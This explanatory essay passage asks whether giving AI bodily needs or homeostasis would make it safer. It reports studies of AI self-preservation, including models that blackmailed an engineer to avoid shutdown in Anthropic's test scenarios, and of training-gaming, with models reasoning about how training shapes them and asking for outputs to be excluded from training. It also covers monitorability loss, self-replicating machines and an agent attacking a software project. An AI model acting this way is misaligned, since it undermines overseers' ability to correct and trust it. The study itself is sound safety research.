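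Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. A user could ask it what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Harnesses already do this with text generators. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2025 and proposed having another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, backed by law and regulation. Their proposal shows that a capable system needn't have drives, but it can't stop people from giving such a system a goal.

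### Self-preservation in systems without bodies

Some AI systems without bodies already behave in ways that look self-preserving. In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional workplaces where they could act unethically to reach a goal. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause in Anthropic's own models. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and left gaps when a model acted through tools. In those cases, the model seemed to treat the situation as the start of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story would. It behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. If they are right, the behaviour came from the records the model was trained on. LeCun's argument does not account for this,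 because a system can learn to act like creatures that fear death, or like the machines they invent in fiction, without sharing their evolution.

The researchers designed the artificial blackmail scenario to tempt the models. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that its purpose was to give policymakers a result vivid enough to remember. The scenario shows what models can do under pressure, but not how often they do it in ordinary work.

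Newer evidence comes from Højmark and Newman's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). While reading records of routine tests at Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI, they noticed that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions might shape future models. It sometimes considered that training could reinforce a bad action and make it more likely, and took this into account when choosing what to do. The tests weren't designed to find this behaviour and didn't mention training.

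OpenAI reports similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and in others its reasoning mentioned that possibility but it went ahead anyway. It also generated requests to leave some of its outputs out of training.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because GLM-5.3 did it only occasionally and seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers shared. On the face of it, developers would want a model to keep bad habits from being reinforced. Højmark and Newman suspect that the behavior grew out of attempts to work out what earns reward, not out of anything like a fear of death. They worry that the same reasoning could help a model with bad goals behave well during training and keep those goals for later.

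Researchers found these examples by reading what the models wrote, and that method may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. So even if future models write fewer such passages, they may still reason this way just as often.

### The case for vulnerable machines

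Damasio, whose somatic marker hypothesis gave bodily feelings a role in decisions, thinks AI's lack of needs is the problem. In 2019, he and Kingson Man proposed robots that would have to keep certain internal conditions within safe limits, a process called homeostasis. Soft materials full of sensors would let such a robot detect damage to itself, and it would judge events partly by their effect on its own condition. Man and Damasio hoped this could lead to something like feelings.

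An account by the USC Dornsife college, where Damasio works, compares current AI to a human sociopath. Sociopaths feel little concern for other people's pain but still fear what might happen to themselves, while AI has neither the concern nor the fear to restrain it. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, apply this to research on artificial empathy. Most of that research aims to make machines recognize emotions and respond suitably. A con artist can do this too, so they argue that a safe robot would also have to be vulnerable and share the feelings it recognizes.

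In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers extend the argument. They have in mind robots that look after old people or work in disaster zones, where nobody can write rules for every situation. An agent that will break down unless it looks after itself has a reason to put some things before others. They think it would also be better able to understand why people need care.

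Their account includes a drive to survive and to "maximize the future capacity to continue doing so". Bengio and colleagues would recognize this as the instrumental goal they most want to avoid. In the coffee example, the robot's only reason to stay on was to deliver coffee. A homeostatic robot would have a reason to stay on in every situation, even when its owner had no further use for it.

### A network that depends on the digits it reads

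The main experiment on homeostatic learning, in *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022), used a small neural network and no robot. The network had to recognize handwritten digits. Some of the digits could also affect its learning rate, which controls how much each mistake changes its weights. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it.

About every 100 images, the network could accept or refuse the effect of the digit it had just read. For example, if the learning rate was 0.0050, a 7 would raise it to 0.0055. The program trained a simulated copy of the network on recent images at each rate, and the network accepted the change if the copy trained at 0.0055 was more accurate.

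The researchers then made the task unstable by swapping labels, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 might be labeled "nine" and every picture of a 9 "zero". They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose learning rate drifted at random, and ran each condition 20 times. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse, and remained so up to about ten swaps in each pass through the data. With 500 swaps, the constant-rate network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic one continued to improve. The results were similar with pictures of clothes.

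So a network that adjusts its own learning rate can cope with a changing world. It is much less clear that vulnerability was the reason. The program tested each change before accepting it, and a network that tested random changes in the same way might have done as well, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. Also, in the published outline of the program, the learning rate changes according to the network's reading of the digit, even when that reading is wrong. A network that mistook a 2 for a 7 would get the effect of a 7, so it could never poison itself by misreading a digit.

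The experiment also did not involve anyone else whom the network could help or harm. It tested whether a stake in the outcome makes a learner more adaptable, not whether it makes a learner kinder. Man and colleagues ask what could go wrong with robots designed for self-preservation. In answer, they repeat Man and Damasio's 2019 proposal to add more feelings, so that the machines can understand other beings' self-interest and empathize with it.

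### From one's own pain to other people's

That answer works only if minding one's own pain leads to minding someone else's. Engineers have tried to build this link directly. *Artificial consciousness* (2023) describes work by the roboticist Minoru Asada, who gave a robot a model of the nerves that carry pain and another of the brain cells thought to mirror other people's states. The aim was for another's pain to set off the robot's own simulated pain. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* also treats empathy as matching another's emotional state, and uses it to make an artificial agent rescue others. Both designs had to add the mirroring, because a robot with only a model of its own pain would protect itself and ignore everybody else.

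People born unable to feel pain provide a test of whether someone must have felt pain to recognize it in others. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 of them with other people. The 12 recognized pain from facial expressions about as well as the others did, but they rated the pain of an injury lower when they had only a description of it or a video in which the victim didn't react. So having felt pain isn't necessary for noticing that somebody else is hurting, but it seems to help when there is little evidence, much as having arms helped people recognize actions shown only as moving dots.

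Having felt pain doesn't guarantee kindness. In experiments by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014), rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain but generally not those of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped rats of that strain but not of their own. All the rats could suffer in the same way, so the difference came from which rats they had lived with.

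Humans are the clearest evidence that having a body and needs is not enough to make an agent safe. The United Nations estimated that there were 458,000 homicides in 2021, all committed by people with bodies, needs and something to lose. Needs themselves start many conflicts, because two hungry creatures may want the same food. And if sociopaths fear for themselves but care little about others, then self-concern doesn't guarantee concern for anyone else.

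Supporters of giving AI bodily needs can reply that living things also do nearly all the caring in the world, and parents look after children partly because they know what hunger and cold are like. This is a fair point, and it suggests that vulnerability is one ingredient of the care people know best. But evolution combined vulnerability with attachment, long childhoods and reputations that are hard to repair. An engineer who copied only the vulnerability would reproduce a cause of conflict without these other ingredients.

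### Machines that feed and reproduce themselves

Living things also reproduce, which is partly why Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, fears lifelike machines more than very intelligent ones. Bacteria feed and multiply with virtually no intelligence, yet he notes that they kill more people than smart bombs do.

One of his examples is a crude robot from 1998, whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If a machine like that could also make its own replacements, he argues, it might spread like zebra mussels, which have invaded North American lakes and clog water pipes. He wants engineering standards that limit machines' ability to take energy directly from the environment, instead of attempts to teach them morality. He also proposes audits of energy use to detect digital systems that have begun to maintain themselves, and containment plans modelled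 on those for epidemics.

Hossaini offers little evidence that such machines are close. A robot that could build another robot would need to obtain metals, chips and motors, which is much harder than learning to avoid obstacles. A software agent could spread more easily, but a ban on solar panels would not stop it from buying or stealing computing time. His test also misses a danger that has already appeared. The agent that attacked a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise had no metabolism and was pursuing a goal people had given it.

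His argument is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to make AI safe by making it more alive. Homeostasis ranges from regulating a learning rate to maintaining a complete metabolism, and his warning applies mostly to machines closer to a complete metabolism. The risk rises sharply when a machine can meet its needs without people. A robot that can recharge only at its owner's house has some reason to stay on good terms with the owner, but it loses that reason if it can recharge anywhere.

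### If the machine could suffer

Giving machines needs may also create a moral problem. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might suffer. This would be worse with software than with animals, since a company could copy a machine in distress thousands of times in an afternoon. *Artificial consciousness* reports that Metzinger, and separately Agarwal and Edelman, have discussed whether a machine could be conscious without suffering, perhaps in something like Buddhist meditative states. But a machine that never minded anything would lack the feature that Damasio's group wants to give it.

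If homeostatic machines feel, making them vulnerable would mean creating beings that can suffer so that they serve people better. If they don't feel, that moral problem goes away, but so does the claim that they share people's feelings. Their designers could still argue that imitating pain without feeling it improves behaviour, but experiments would have to show that it works better than other kinds of training.

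Safety measures would also become harder to justify. Operators can now switch off, retrain or delete an AI system without asking whether they are wronging it. A machine that dreaded being switched off would have a motive to resist, and some people would take its side. Bengio and colleagues warn that well-meaning people might give AI a wish to survive simply because they want more human-like company.

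### Teaching values without needs

In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (2025), seven written responses (8.3%) asked for a robot that understands human pain but has no feelings of its own. Developers are trying something similar by training language models to act on values.

Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of training older Claude models to behave better. They mainly measured how often a model did something seriously wrong in fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

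A different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked at least as well. It took 3 million tokens of these conversations to reach a rate of about 1%, compared with 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate rose to 19%.

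They also trained a model on documents about those principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The result makes sense if the model had learned its bad behaviour from fiction. A generator can apparently learn better behaviour from text without having bodily needs.

Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so it could have hidden the problem without solving it. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas generalized better. Even so, a fall to 1% in fictional scenarios isn't enough to predict how a model will behave in a long task that its trainers never imagined.

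In December 2026, Lindsey, who leads work on interpreting Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the replays of the UK incident, in which a model could explain why an attack was harmful but continued with it anyway.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more hopeful evidence. AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But researchers had already defined these faults and learned to measure them. Lindsey's concern includes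 contexts that nobody thought to test, so both findings can be right.

Bodily needs might generalize better than trained values in one respect, because a machine would need energy in every situation, whereas it may apply a lesson about blackmail only when something looks like blackmail. But the need for energy would make the machine concerned only for itself. It would still have to recognize who else could be hurt in unfamiliar situations and give their interests weight. Value training has the same difficulty, but it doesn't add a motive to resist correction, as bodily needs would.

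### Sensors, tools, robot bodies and survival needs

"Embodiment" covers several changes to a machine that affect risk differently. Sensors probably reduce risk a little. A care robot that can see a person wince has a chance to stop, and a system that observes the results of its actions can correct mistakes. Sensors won't help much if the system already has evidence that it is doing harm and carries on.

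Giving an AI tools increases the risk to other people. Bengio and colleagues point out that internet access greatly widens what an AI can do, given what human hackers achieve with it and how many leaders could now run an organization remotely. Tools also give the agent feedback that corrects its errors, so the net effect on safety depends on what the agent can reach and whether someone can undo its mistakes. A coding agent confined to a test computer gets most of this feedback with little of the risk.

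An AI with a robot body could injure people directly. But a single robot is slow, stays in one place and can't copy its body over a network, so its owner can usually find it and turn it off. That would be harder with large numbers of robots. At present, even a hostile AI would need people to run power stations and repair computers. Bengio and colleagues think this dependence limits what it could do, and robots able to do that work would remove the limit.

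Giving AI survival needs is the change most likely to make it more dangerous. Self-preservation would become an end in itself rather than a means to other goals, and no experiment has yet shown that such needs make AI care about people. The added danger could be small for a simple machine whose needs only people can meet. Many robot vacuum cleaners already return to their dock when the battery runs low, which is a basic form of homeostasis. If someone blocks the dock, the vacuum cleaner stops, but a machine that could plan would have a reason to move that person out of the way.
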